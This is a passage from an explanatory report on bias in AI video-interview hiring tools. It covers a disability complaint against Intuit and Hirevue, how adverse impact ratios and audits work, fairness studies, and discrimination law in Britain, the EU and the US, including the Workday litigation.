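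At the end of the 2023 tax season, D.K. told the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that Hirevue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it, but D.K. heard of no changes. In spring 2024, with her manager's encouragement, she applied to become a seasonal manager. On 21 June, Intuit invited her to a Hirevue interview in an email that gave no information about adjustments for disabled people.

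D.K. asked for live captions typed by a trained person so that she could follow the spoken instructions and questions. She did not ask to skip the interview because she feared this would hurt her chances. The complaint says Intuit did not provide the captioner and told her she could turn on subtitles in Hirevue. It says she found no such option when she started the interview and relied on Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words. In her account for the ACLU of Florida, she says instead that subtitles were missing for some of the content. In both versions, she lacked reliable text for parts of the interview, which made up most of the roughly three-hour assessment.

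Intuit rejected D.K. on 13 August 2024. Six weeks later, she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers", adapt her communication style to different audiences and "[p]ractice active listening". She believed Hirevue's automated analysis had produced this feedback, because of the return address and the generic wording.

The complaint argues that Hirevue's software was likely to mistranscribe D.K. and score her lower as a result. It cites research in which several speech recognisers made ten times as many errors with deaf and hard of hearing speakers, getting half their words wrong on average, which implies an error rate of roughly 5% for the comparison group. It also cites studies that found higher error rates for Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers. This research concerns other people and recognisers in general. The complaint contains no transcript of D.K.'s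 interview and no score.

The ACLU of Colorado filed the complaint on 19 March 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). HR Dive reported that both companies rejected the allegations. Hirevue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

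If Friedman is right, there was no Hirevue score for speech recognition errors to lower. The feedback email does not show whether a person or software assessed D.K.'s answers, since a person who found her accent hard to follow could have given the same advice. Intuit's records should show this, but she says that Intuit shared little when she asked for her personnel file.

The allegation about captions does not depend on how anyone scored the interview, because a deaf applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage even if a person watches every answer. If D.K.'s account is correct, Intuit's general statement about accommodations does not explain why she got neither a captioner nor working subtitles. Whether the law required Intuit to provide a captioner is a separate question.

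The two agencies first investigate whether there is enough evidence of discrimination, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. They can then try to broker a settlement, and D.K. may eventually be able to sue. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a case page from lawyers representing her, listed no outcome in November 2025, and no finding or settlement is publicly known. The lack of news is not evidence for either side, because US law bars the EEOC from publishing the complaints it receives.

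The ACLU has since raised similar concerns about another vendor, Criteria Corporation. In October 2026, it asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the company, mainly over a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. According to ACLU (2026), the complaint also alleges that the company's AI video interviews may work less well for disabled applicants and people with accents.

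### Newer recognisers and AI interviewers

Better recognition leaves more of a candidate's answer intact, and the fall in Whisper's invented text for people who stammer is a clear improvement. But the remaining errors can be harder to spot. Sridhar and Wu found that the second version of Whisper often added blocks of unrelated text, while the third often added just a word or two to complete a sentence. A recruiter would notice an advertisement for a YouTube channel in the middle of an answer, but not a plausible ending that the candidate never said.

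AI interviewers can give candidates a chance to correct errors, but they can also make new ones. Hirevue (2026) launched a voice-based AI interviewer on 18 June. Such software could ask a candidate to repeat an unclear answer, which a recorded interview can't do. It could also mistranscribe an answer and ask about something the candidate never mentioned, or mistake a silent block in someone's stammer for the end of an answer and start talking.

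A spoken conversation may also be harder for deaf candidates than a recorded interview. An employer can write and check subtitles for a fixed set of questions in advance, but the software makes up its follow-up questions during the call, so captions for them have to appear immediately. The software already has the text of its questions, so showing it on screen should be easy if the developer plans for it. Hirevue's launch announcement mentions neither captions nor error rates for different accents or disabilities.

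The AI Interviewer rates fluency and pronunciation, so it may transcribe every word correctly and still give a candidate a lower score because of her stammer or accent. Better speech recognition won't fix this. An employer hiring for a telephone job may have good reason to test whether customers will understand a candidate, but for a job that involves little speaking, the rating could penalise a disability or a foreign accent for no benefit.

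An employer can measure how much recognition errors affect scores in its own interviews. People would correct the transcripts of a few hundred answers, including enough from deaf candidates, people who stammer and speakers with different accents, and the vendor would score both the original and corrected versions. If the corrections raised some groups' scores more than others', recognition errors had put those groups at a disadvantage. To check for dialect bias, the vendor could rewrite the same answers in different dialects and score them again.

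## Measuring differences between groups

An employer with a few hundred scored interviews can compare how often applicants from different groups pass. The comparison does not identify the cause of a gap, which might be poor speech transcription, a penalty for not smiling or a difference in the answers. But it requires only the results and each applicant's group, so an outsider can do it without knowing how the software works.

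### The adverse impact ratio

The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women record an interview, and 60 of the men and 42 of the women go through:

adverse impact ratio = (42 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 100) = 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. In this example, 48 women would have had to go through to reach 0.80. The EEOC calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate and not proof of unlawful discrimination. The rule is also based on US practice and may not suit the EU, according to Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*

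With few applicants, the ratio depends heavily on chance. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women go through, the ratio is 0.67, and one more woman would raise it to 0.83. Even if the software gave everyone a 50% chance, a gap of two or more people would appear about half the time. With 100 people in each group and the same 50% chance, a gap as large as that between 60 and 42 people would appear about 1% of the time.

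Large numbers create the opposite problem. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,400 of 10,000 women go through, the ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the rule. But 600 fewer women go through, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain.

The ratio of the groups' selection rates also depends on the cut-off. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The ratio is 0.93 if the employer advances 80% of all applicants, 0.85 if it advances half, and 0.70 if it advances only the top 10%. Two employers could therefore use the same software on similar applicants, and only the more selective one would have a ratio below 0.80.

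A ratio can also look fine for sex and for race while hiding a gap for people who share two characteristics:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White applicants | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Black applicants | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

Overall, 55% of men and 51% of women go through, a ratio of 0.93. The ratio for Black and white applicants is also 0.93. But 42% of Black women go through, compared with 60% of both white women and Black men, a ratio of 0.70. Checking combinations such as race and sex is worthwhile, but it divides applicants into smaller groups, so more ratios will fall below 0.80 by chance.

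### Equal selection rates and equal accuracy

Equal selection rates do not guarantee that the software works equally well for everyone. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would do the job well. The software selects 40 people from each group, so the ratio of selection rates is 1.0. But only 24 of the selected women would do well, compared with 36 of the selected men. A good male candidate therefore has a 72% chance of being selected, compared with 48% for an equally good female candidate.

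Software can also be equally accurate for both groups but select them at different rates. If 60 men and 30 women would do the job well, and the software selects 80% of the good candidates from each group and nobody else, it selects 48 men and 24 women, a ratio of 0.50. The employer could equalise the rates only by treating good male and female candidates differently or by selecting some people who would do badly. Whether the gap is acceptable depends largely on whether the employer has measured "doing well" fairly.

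These are two of the possible definitions of fairness. Researchers have proposed more than 20 and disagree about when to use each, according to *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022). A vendor that describes its software as fair should therefore say which definition it means.

### Studies of video interviews

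*Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) measured both selection rates and accuracy. In the study, 733 people, mostly students, answered six questions on video for an imaginary managerial job. Trained assistants, usually four per person, rated how hireable each one seemed. The researchers then picked 262 men and 262 women whose average ratings were almost identical, so a fair model should have selected about as many women as men.

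They trained models on words, voice and image, separately and together, and calculated the adverse impact ratio for the 10% of people with the highest scores.

| What the model used | Correlation with raters' ranking | Correlation for women minus correlation for men | Adverse impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | .45 | .04 | 0.87 |
| Voice | .35 | .07 | 0.87 |
| Image | .16 | .15 | 0.52 |
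| All three | .46 | .09 | 0.76 |

Adding the voice and image to the words raised the correlation by only .01, but it more than doubled the difference in accuracy between women and men and brought the ratio of their selection rates below 0.80. The models were more accurate for women. The ratios do not show which sex the models selected less often, because the researchers always divided the lower rate by the higher one.

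This way of calculating the ratio also makes the results less conclusive than they look. The top 10% of 524 people is only 52. If someone drew 52 names at random, the ratio would average about 0.82, because one sex would usually be ahead by luck. It would be 0.76 or lower in about 30% of draws, and 0.52 or lower in about 1%. Booth and colleagues trained each model 100 times, but this does not solve the problem because they always used the same people. The result for the image is therefore fairly strong evidence of unequal selection, but the combined model's result and its accuracy gap of .09 could easily be due to chance.

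Other researchers examined whether accurate software can still discriminate. They rebuilt two of the top systems from the ChaLearn First Impressions competition, which used 10,000 fifteen-second clips from YouTube. Online workers had judged whether to invite each speaker to a job interview, and the systems learned to predict these judgements. Both were more than 98% accurate on the researchers' measure.

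Women had received slightly higher ratings than men, but the difference was too small to breach the four-fifths rule. The systems widened this difference, and men's ratio fell below 0.80 several times. Asian speakers had received higher ratings than white speakers, but both systems scored Asian speakers lower on average. One system also gave Black speakers a ratio below 0.80.

High overall accuracy can hide such errors because small groups barely affect it. If a group makes up 3% of the sample, doubling the average error for that group raises the overall average by only 3%. The researchers suspected that the systems had been trained on too few Asian speakers, though they could not rule out chance in such a small group. The clips were also mostly video blogs, which differ from interviews. But the researchers looked into 29 companies that offered automated selection and found that one had used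 these same clips to train its product.

Differences can also arise before anyone trains a model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the human ratings in their mock interview dataset, described earlier, varied with age, gender, education and ethnicity. Four of the recruiters' five ratings differed significantly by gender, and all five differed by education. Ethnicity had no clear effect on the recruiters' ratings, but this is weak reassurance because 467 of the 646 participants were white and the researchers merged the smallest ethnic groups into one.

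Gender explained only 2.4% of the variation in the recruiters' ratings of overall interview performance, after accounting for the other characteristics. Small differences in average ratings still matter when an employer selects only the highest-rated candidates. If the whole effect were a difference between two groups of equal size, selecting the top 10% would give an adverse impact ratio of about 0.57. The real ratio may be higher, because some of the effect may come from the 28 non-binary participants.

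The psychologists' personality ratings depended less on demographics when participants answered questions designed to bring out a particular trait. Education, for example, affected four of the six ratings based on general questions but had no significant effect on those based on the trait-specific questions. Better questions may therefore reduce differences between groups without changing the software. However, a difference in ratings is not always bias. Gender had its largest effect on the psychologists' ratings of emotionality, explaining 18% of the variation, but it also explained 13% of the variation in how participants described their own emotionality.

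### Reducing the differences

Developers can try to reduce a gap by changing the features, the training data or the goal of the training. All three methods require them to know or guess which group each person in the training data belongs to.

Dropping features is the easiest method to understand. Booth and colleagues first trained a model to predict people's gender from the features. They removed the ten most predictive features, retrained the model, and repeated this until its predictions were no better than chance. About two thirds of the word features remained, but only 8 of the 125 voice features and none of the 250 visual ones.

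A new hireability model trained on the remaining features was equally accurate for men and women, and its adverse impact ratio was 0.87 instead of 0.76. It was less accurate overall, as the correlation with the raters' ranking fell from .46 to .38. Booth and colleagues consider this the best balance. But the model that used all the words and nothing else had a correlation of .45, the same ratio of 0.87 and an accuracy gap between men and women of only .04. On these figures, an employer would do nearly as well on fairness, and better on accuracy, by leaving out the voice and image.

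The researchers also tried standardising each feature separately for men and women, so that the model compared a man's pitch only with other men's. This raised the ratio to 0.81 but did not reduce the accuracy gap. Booth and colleagues advise against this method, partly because US law has banned this kind of adjustment since 1991.

Reweighting changes how much each person counts during training. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women in the training data have high ratings. If ratings were unrelated to sex, each group would have 50. The developer therefore gives each highly rated woman a weight of 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 and each highly rated man a weight of 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83. For low ratings, the weights are reversed, so each man gets 1.25 and each woman 0.83. In the weighted data, men and women have the same share of high ratings.

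Reweighting removes some of any bias the raters had, but it makes the predictions worse if the difference between groups was real. It also adds no new information about small groups. When one deaf applicant counts as much as ten others, the model may treat that person's way of speaking as typical of deaf people.

A developer can also penalise group differences during training. Normally, the software looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. With a penalty, it minimises this instead:

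total = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ (lambda), the weight given to the gap when it is added to the error. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.30, while another has an error of 0.22 and a gap of 0.05. The software selects the model with the lower total. With λ at 0, that is the first model. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.230 and 0.225, so it selects the second. In setting λ, the developer decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, and the employers who buy the software may not know about this decision.

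This trade-off may not always be necessary. *FairSSL* (Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that penalises differences between the representations a model forms of different people's recordings. This limits how far apart the average scores of two groups can be. The method improved fairness without making predictions worse on health data, but a vendor would have to test it on interviews. *FairSSL* also notes that studies disagree about whether combining signals makes models less fair. Booth and colleagues found that it did, while a later study found improvements in both accuracy and fairness.

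### What audits have covered

The outside audit that Hirevue released in 2021 covered one type of assessment for early-career candidates. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, has since led to many more audits. It requires an independent bias audit every year for automated tools used in hiring or promotion. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, says employers may not use such a tool without an audit and the required notices. They must also publish a summary of the results.

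The auditor calculates adverse impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison can make a tool look fairer than it is in use. In the bell-curve example above, the audit would report a ratio of 0.85 even if the employer advanced only the top 10%, where the ratio was 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144.

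Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACLU, analysed the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. Every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex. The audits could leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, so many gave no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

Missing information was an even bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In the first example above, 42 of 100 women went through and the men's rate was 60%. Suppose the software had also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.47 if none of them went through (42 out of 150 women) and 1.02 if all of them did (92 out of 150), so the published figure of 0.70 would look much more precise than it was.

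Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. This worst case assumes that everyone with missing information belongs to the same group. If those people resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

Employers can also rely on an audit that includes little or none of their own data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of Hirevue tools that seemed to contain results from the same analyses. This isn't necessarily a breach, because the law allows companies to pool data. But an applicant to JetBlue can't tell whether the figures reflect JetBlue's jobs and cut-offs. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants, but some generated scores at random, so their results provide no information about the tool.

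### How New York's law works in practice

Few employers publish audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. *New Research*, Consumer Reports' account of the same project, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

An employer without an audit isn't necessarily breaking the law, because the law applies only if the software replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying solely on the software's output, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats an interview score as one factor among several can decide for itself that it needs no audit. Outsiders can't check that decision without knowing how its recruiters use the scores.

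The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Since the department mostly waited for complaints before acting, misdirected calls could leave it with little to investigate.

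Each violation can cost an employer up to $1,500 a day. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) predicted more aggressive enforcement by the department, which has more money and staff under its new commissioner. The forecast covers the department's work in general, so employers that use hiring software may not notice a difference.

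### Why audits rarely cover disability

Local Law 144 does not require auditors to examine disability or age. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the characteristics that the law lists. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found that industry lobbying contributed to this narrow focus.

Even a willing auditor would struggle to calculate a useful ratio for disabled applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 30% go through, and ten of the applicants stammer. If the software treats everyone alike, about three of the ten should go through, but one or none would go through by chance about 15% of the time. A ratio of 0.33 would therefore be weak evidence of bias. The ten would also make up only 1% of applicants, and New York lets auditors leave out groups below 2%. The auditor would know about them only if they had disclosed their stammer.

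Combining all disabled applicants gives a larger group but can hide a disadvantage that affects only some of them. A wheelchair user may get the same score as anyone else, while a deaf applicant loses points because of an inaccurate transcript. If most disabled applicants have conditions that don't affect the score, the overall ratio may look acceptable.

Auditors could instead recruit people with particular conditions and test the software on them. For example, they could compare scores from original and corrected transcripts, which does not require a selection rate. They might learn more about how the software treats people who stammer from a few dozen volunteers than from the records of thousands of applicants whose disabilities are unknown.

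### The comparison with human interviewers

Even if the software's results differ between groups, human recruiters might not do better. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments in which recruiters preferred otherwise identical CVs with male or white-sounding names. On real recruitment platforms, people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4 to 19% fewer messages from recruiters. An employer considering interview software should therefore compare the software's adverse impact ratio with that of its current hiring process, not with a perfect 1.0.

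Kaya and Bogers made such a comparison for written applications at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, recruiters could review a list of candidates suggested by AI or ignore it and search the CV database themselves. Across 58,765 vacancies, recruiters working without the AI produced lists that were fairer to men and women than the AI's lists. The lists were fairest when recruiters reviewed the AI's suggestions first and then did their own search.

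The recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so differences between vacancies may explain part of the result. Jobindex also hid applicants' names, photos and gender from the recruiters. People reviewing video interviews see and hear the applicants, so they might do less well. Even so, the study is a good reason for people to consider candidates below the software's top ranks, as well as check the ones it recommends.

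The best experiment on interviews is still Jabarian and Henkel's randomised comparison of AI voice agents and human recruiters. Because people made every hiring decision, the 12% increase in offers must have come from the way the AI conducted the interviews, perhaps by drawing out more useful answers. The experiment did not test whether software would have scored those answers as fairly or accurately as people did.

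An overall increase in offers does not show how different groups fared. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 men and 100 of every 1,000 women received offers after human-led interviews. A 12% increase could mean 112 offers for each group, which keeps the ratio of women's to men's offer rates at 1.0. It could also mean 124 offers for men and still 100 for women, which lowers the ratio to 0.81.

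## How discrimination law applies

A gap in selection rates is not unlawful in itself. Someone has to bring a claim, and the employer can then defend whatever caused the gap. The invented applicant with facial paralysis who gave the same answers as Dana, here called Ruth, illustrates how such a claim would work. She missed the 4.85 cut-off only because her lip corners moved so little. Ruth knows none of this and has only a standard rejection email. Nobody at the company has watched her video.

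### Indirect discrimination in Great Britain

Ruth is disabled under the Equality Act 2010 if she has an impairment with a substantial, long-term effect on everyday activities. Facial paralysis that makes eating or speaking difficult would probably qualify. The Act also treats severe disfigurement as having a substantial effect.

To claim indirect discrimination, Ruth has to identify a "provision, criterion or practice" that the employer applies to everyone. She could challenge the cut-off of 4.85, which should be easy to prove from the employer's instructions to recruiters. Or she could challenge the scoring of facial movement, which is harder to prove because only the vendor may know the details, but also harder for the employer to defend.

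She then has to show that the practice puts people with her disability at a particular disadvantage, and that it put her at that disadvantage. Under the Act, the relevant group is people with the same disability, so an acceptable pass rate for disabled applicants in general would not defeat her claim. Ruth may not need pass rates if the vendor's documents show that the model lowers scores when the lip corners move little, because medical evidence about facial paralysis could then supply the remaining proof.

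Statistics help most when nobody can explain a gap. In Essop v Home Office, civil servants had to pass a test to become eligible for promotion, and ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, for reasons no one knew. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2017 that the claimants did not have to explain the gap, which helps anyone challenging a model with thousands of features. An employer can still defeat an individual's claim by showing that the claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing. Ruth's employer might say that her answers were weak, and she doesn't have the breakdown of her score that would refute this.

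Once Ruth has shown the disadvantage, the employer must prove that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Finding good salespeople among 300 applicants at a reasonable cost is a legitimate aim. Whether the tool is proportionate depends partly on whether it works, so the employer needs evidence that it identifies good salespeople. Agreement with human raters would be weak evidence, because the raters may also have preferred people who smiled. A study linking the scores to later sales would be much stronger evidence.

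Even a good study of the overall score might not justify the part that harmed Ruth. Suppose the score's correlation with sales is .24 when the model uses facial movement and .23 when it doesn't. The employer could stop using facial movement and lose almost no predictive accuracy, so a tribunal would have good reason to find its use disproportionate. Hirevue said that nonverbal data contributed only 4% of a model's predictive power even for jobs with a lot of customer contact, which is a small benefit compared with the harm of excluding people like Ruth.

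Ruth could also claim discrimination arising from disability. She would have to show that the employer treated her unfavourably because of something that results from her disability, here the limited movement of her lips. She would not need to compare groups, though the employer could justify the treatment in the same way. The employer also has a defence if it did not know about her disability and had no good reason to know. An employer that never watched the video might try this defence, and Ruth would reply that it could have found out by watching.

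### The evidence applicants lack

To argue any of these claims well, Ruth needs her score, the cut-off, the weight given to facial movement and any validity study, all of which the employer and the vendor hold. Results for other people with facial paralysis would also help, but perhaps nobody has collected them.

British law only partly eases the problem. If Ruth proves facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate. A rejection email alone is not enough to support that inference. Data protection law may give her access to her own score, but not to other applicants' results. The tribunal can order the employer to hand over documents, but only after Ruth has decided to bring a claim, with little idea whether it is a good one.

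EU law is similar. The Employment Equality Directive of 2000 covers disability, age, religion or belief, and sexual orientation, and other directives cover race and sex. Ruth would sue under the national law that implements the directive. The employer would have to show that its means were "appropriate and necessary", and the burden of proof moves to the employer once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In disability cases, the directive also lets the employer answer an indirect discrimination claim by showing that national law already obliges it to remove the disadvantage through reasonable accommodation.

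In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a rejected job applicant's access to evidence. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, had applied twice to a German company, which rejected her without an interview and would not say whether it had hired someone else. The court held that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that a complete refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination. An employer that refuses to explain a video score therefore takes some risk, though the applicant would still need other facts to support a claim.

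### Disparate impact under Title VII

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It does not cover disability, so Ruth can't use it to claim discrimination based on her paralysis. It would apply if the same tool rejected more women or more Black applicants.

US courts developed disparate impact from Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance, and both requirements disproportionately excluded Black people. The Supreme Court held this unlawful, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress later wrote the theory into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice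 Department opinion opposed to the theory as agencies have applied it, sets out the three steps of a claim.

If a video tool advances far more men than women, a rejected woman must first prove that a particular practice caused the difference. If recruiters also screened the applicants' CVs, the employer could argue that the CV screening caused it. The statute lets her challenge the whole process when its parts can't be separated for analysis. This may help her when a model combines words, voice and face.

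The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, recognise three kinds of validity evidence for this purpose.

| Kind of evidence | What it has to show | Example for a sales job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion-related | Scores go with important parts of job performance | People with higher interview scores sell more |
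| Content | The test is a fair sample of the work | Candidates make a mock sales call |
| Construct | The test measures a trait that matters in the job | Scores reflect persuasiveness, and persuasive people do better |

Liff and colleagues found a link between Hirevue's scores and job performance, which is criterion-related evidence. That evidence comes from transcripts, so a vendor that scores faces could not rely on it.

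If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that has a smaller impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. One obvious candidate is scoring only the applicant's words. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, this was almost as accurate as scoring words, voice and image together, and the gap between men's and women's selection rates was smaller. Under the British test, the employer itself would have to address such an alternative as part of proving that its tool was proportionate.

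### Ruth's claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) is better suited to Ruth's case. It bans tests and selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability", unless the employer shows that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because the ban covers an individual as well as a class of people, Ruth can rely on the tool's effect on her. She still has to prove that the facial measurement caused her to lose the place, so she needs the breakdown of her own score, but not anyone else's.

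The Act also requires employers to choose and run tests so that the results reflect an applicant's abilities rather than any impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure those skills. In 2022 guidance, the EEOC gave a similar example of video software that rates problem-solving from speech patterns and is unlikely to score someone with a speech impediment fairly. The agency removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, but the Act did not change.

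### The duty to adjust

An employer can break the law by refusing to change a valid test for one disabled person. In Britain, the duty to make changes arises when a practice puts a disabled applicant at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled, where "substantial" means more than minor or trivial. The applicant does not need group statistics. To justify refusing, the employer has to show that the change would have been unreasonable, not just that the tool predicts sales well. The corresponding test is "disproportionate burden" in the EU directive and "undue hardship" in the ADA.

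A recruiter could watch Ruth's video and rate her answers without the score. The vendor could switch off the facial features, or the employer could interview her live. Having a recruiter watch the video would take perhaps half an hour, so a large employer would struggle to argue that this was unreasonable. The recruiter would also need to know about the paralysis, because a person can misread Ruth's face as the software did.

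An applicant with Asperger's syndrome asked Britain's Government Legal Service to let her give short written answers in a multiple-choice test of judgement. It refused, and she failed. In 2017, the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld her claims for indirect discrimination and failure to make adjustments. Testing applicants' decision-making was a legitimate aim, but the employer could have tested hers another way.

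She knew what the test involved, and so did D.K., who says she asked Intuit for a captioner. But Ruth does not know that the software measures her lips. In Britain, the duty applies only if the employer knows or ought to know that an applicant is disabled and likely to be at a disadvantage, and the ADA covers only "known" limitations. So Ruth will usually have to ask for an adjustment, but an email offering "adjustments if you need them" gives her no reason to. For this safeguard to work, employers have to tell applicants, before they record, what the software measures.

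An applicant who refuses AI scoring on Hirevue's consent page gets a human rating without having to disclose a disability, which partly avoids the problem.

### Whether the vendor is liable

Ruth's most obvious claim is against the employer, which chose the tool and rejected her. In Britain, an employer is responsible for what its agents do with its authority, so it can't avoid liability by blaming the vendor. The agent can also be liable, but it is unsettled whether supplying scoring software makes a company an agent.

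Mobley v. Workday, the leading US case on this question, concerns tools that screen job applications, not video. Derek Mobley and three other applicants accuse Workday, a large seller of human resources software, of discriminating through these tools, which Workday denies. Mobley argues that US discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and that Workday became one when employers delegated part of their hiring to it. He does not claim that Workday would have employed him, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The EEOC filed a brief supporting vendor liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

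In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. She found it plausible that the customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

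On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that she thought common evidence could settle whether the system had a disparate impact on older applicants, even though customers use Workday's recommendations in different ways. The group may include millions of people. Workday can still argue later that the applicants' situations are too different for a joint claim.

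Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but a 2017 ruling in Lin's own district held that the law does protect them. According to HR Dive, Workday contended that a later Supreme Court decision, which stopped courts deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, had undermined the 2017 ruling. Lin disagreed. A higher court could still agree with Workday, which would remove the largest part of the case.

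Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* describes an order of 22 June 2026 that may matter more to vendors. Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct even if its customers were not liable, including to applicants who live in other states. Lin also let one applicant argue that software can screen out ill people through indirect signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American applicant and struck out a new argument that Workday was itself an employer, because the applicants did not have permission to add either.

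None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminated. Mobley also asked to represent a wider class, and that request was still pending in early 2026, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

The agent theory could apply to video vendors, depending on how much employers leave to the software. In Hirevue's three-tier example, recruiters advance the top group based on the score and may never watch the bottom group's videos. An applicant could argue that the employer has delegated those decisions. Hirevue would reply that the employer sets the thresholds and makes the final decision. A platform that only stores recordings for people to watch probably faces little risk under Mobley.

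### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of ending the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped disparate impact from their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). A president can use an executive order to direct what federal agencies enforce, but not to repeal a statute.

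On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its rules on disparate impact under Title VII were unconstitutional. The Office argues that employers who fear being sued over unequal results will make decisions based on race. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. To avoid this, the Office wants courts to treat disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination.

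For a video tool, this reading would change each step of a claim. The applicant would need strong proof that the tool itself caused the gap. The employer would only have to show that the tool was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and the Office presumes that selection procedures are job-related. An employer could then defend scoring smiles without any study, by pointing out that salespeople smile at customers. The applicant's alternative would have to work just as well and cost no more, and the employer would win if that were reasonably debatable. Booth and colleagues' words-only model might not qualify as an alternative because it was very slightly less accurate.

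The Office's complaint about the Uniform Guidelines is fair, since they list 34 essential items for documenting a single criterion-related study and few small employers could produce such a study. But the Office's own standard is very low for a statute that uses the word "necessity". The Office also has to explain Griggs, where the Supreme Court ruled against an employer despite a finding of no discriminatory intent. It replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, because the company had segregated its jobs by race.

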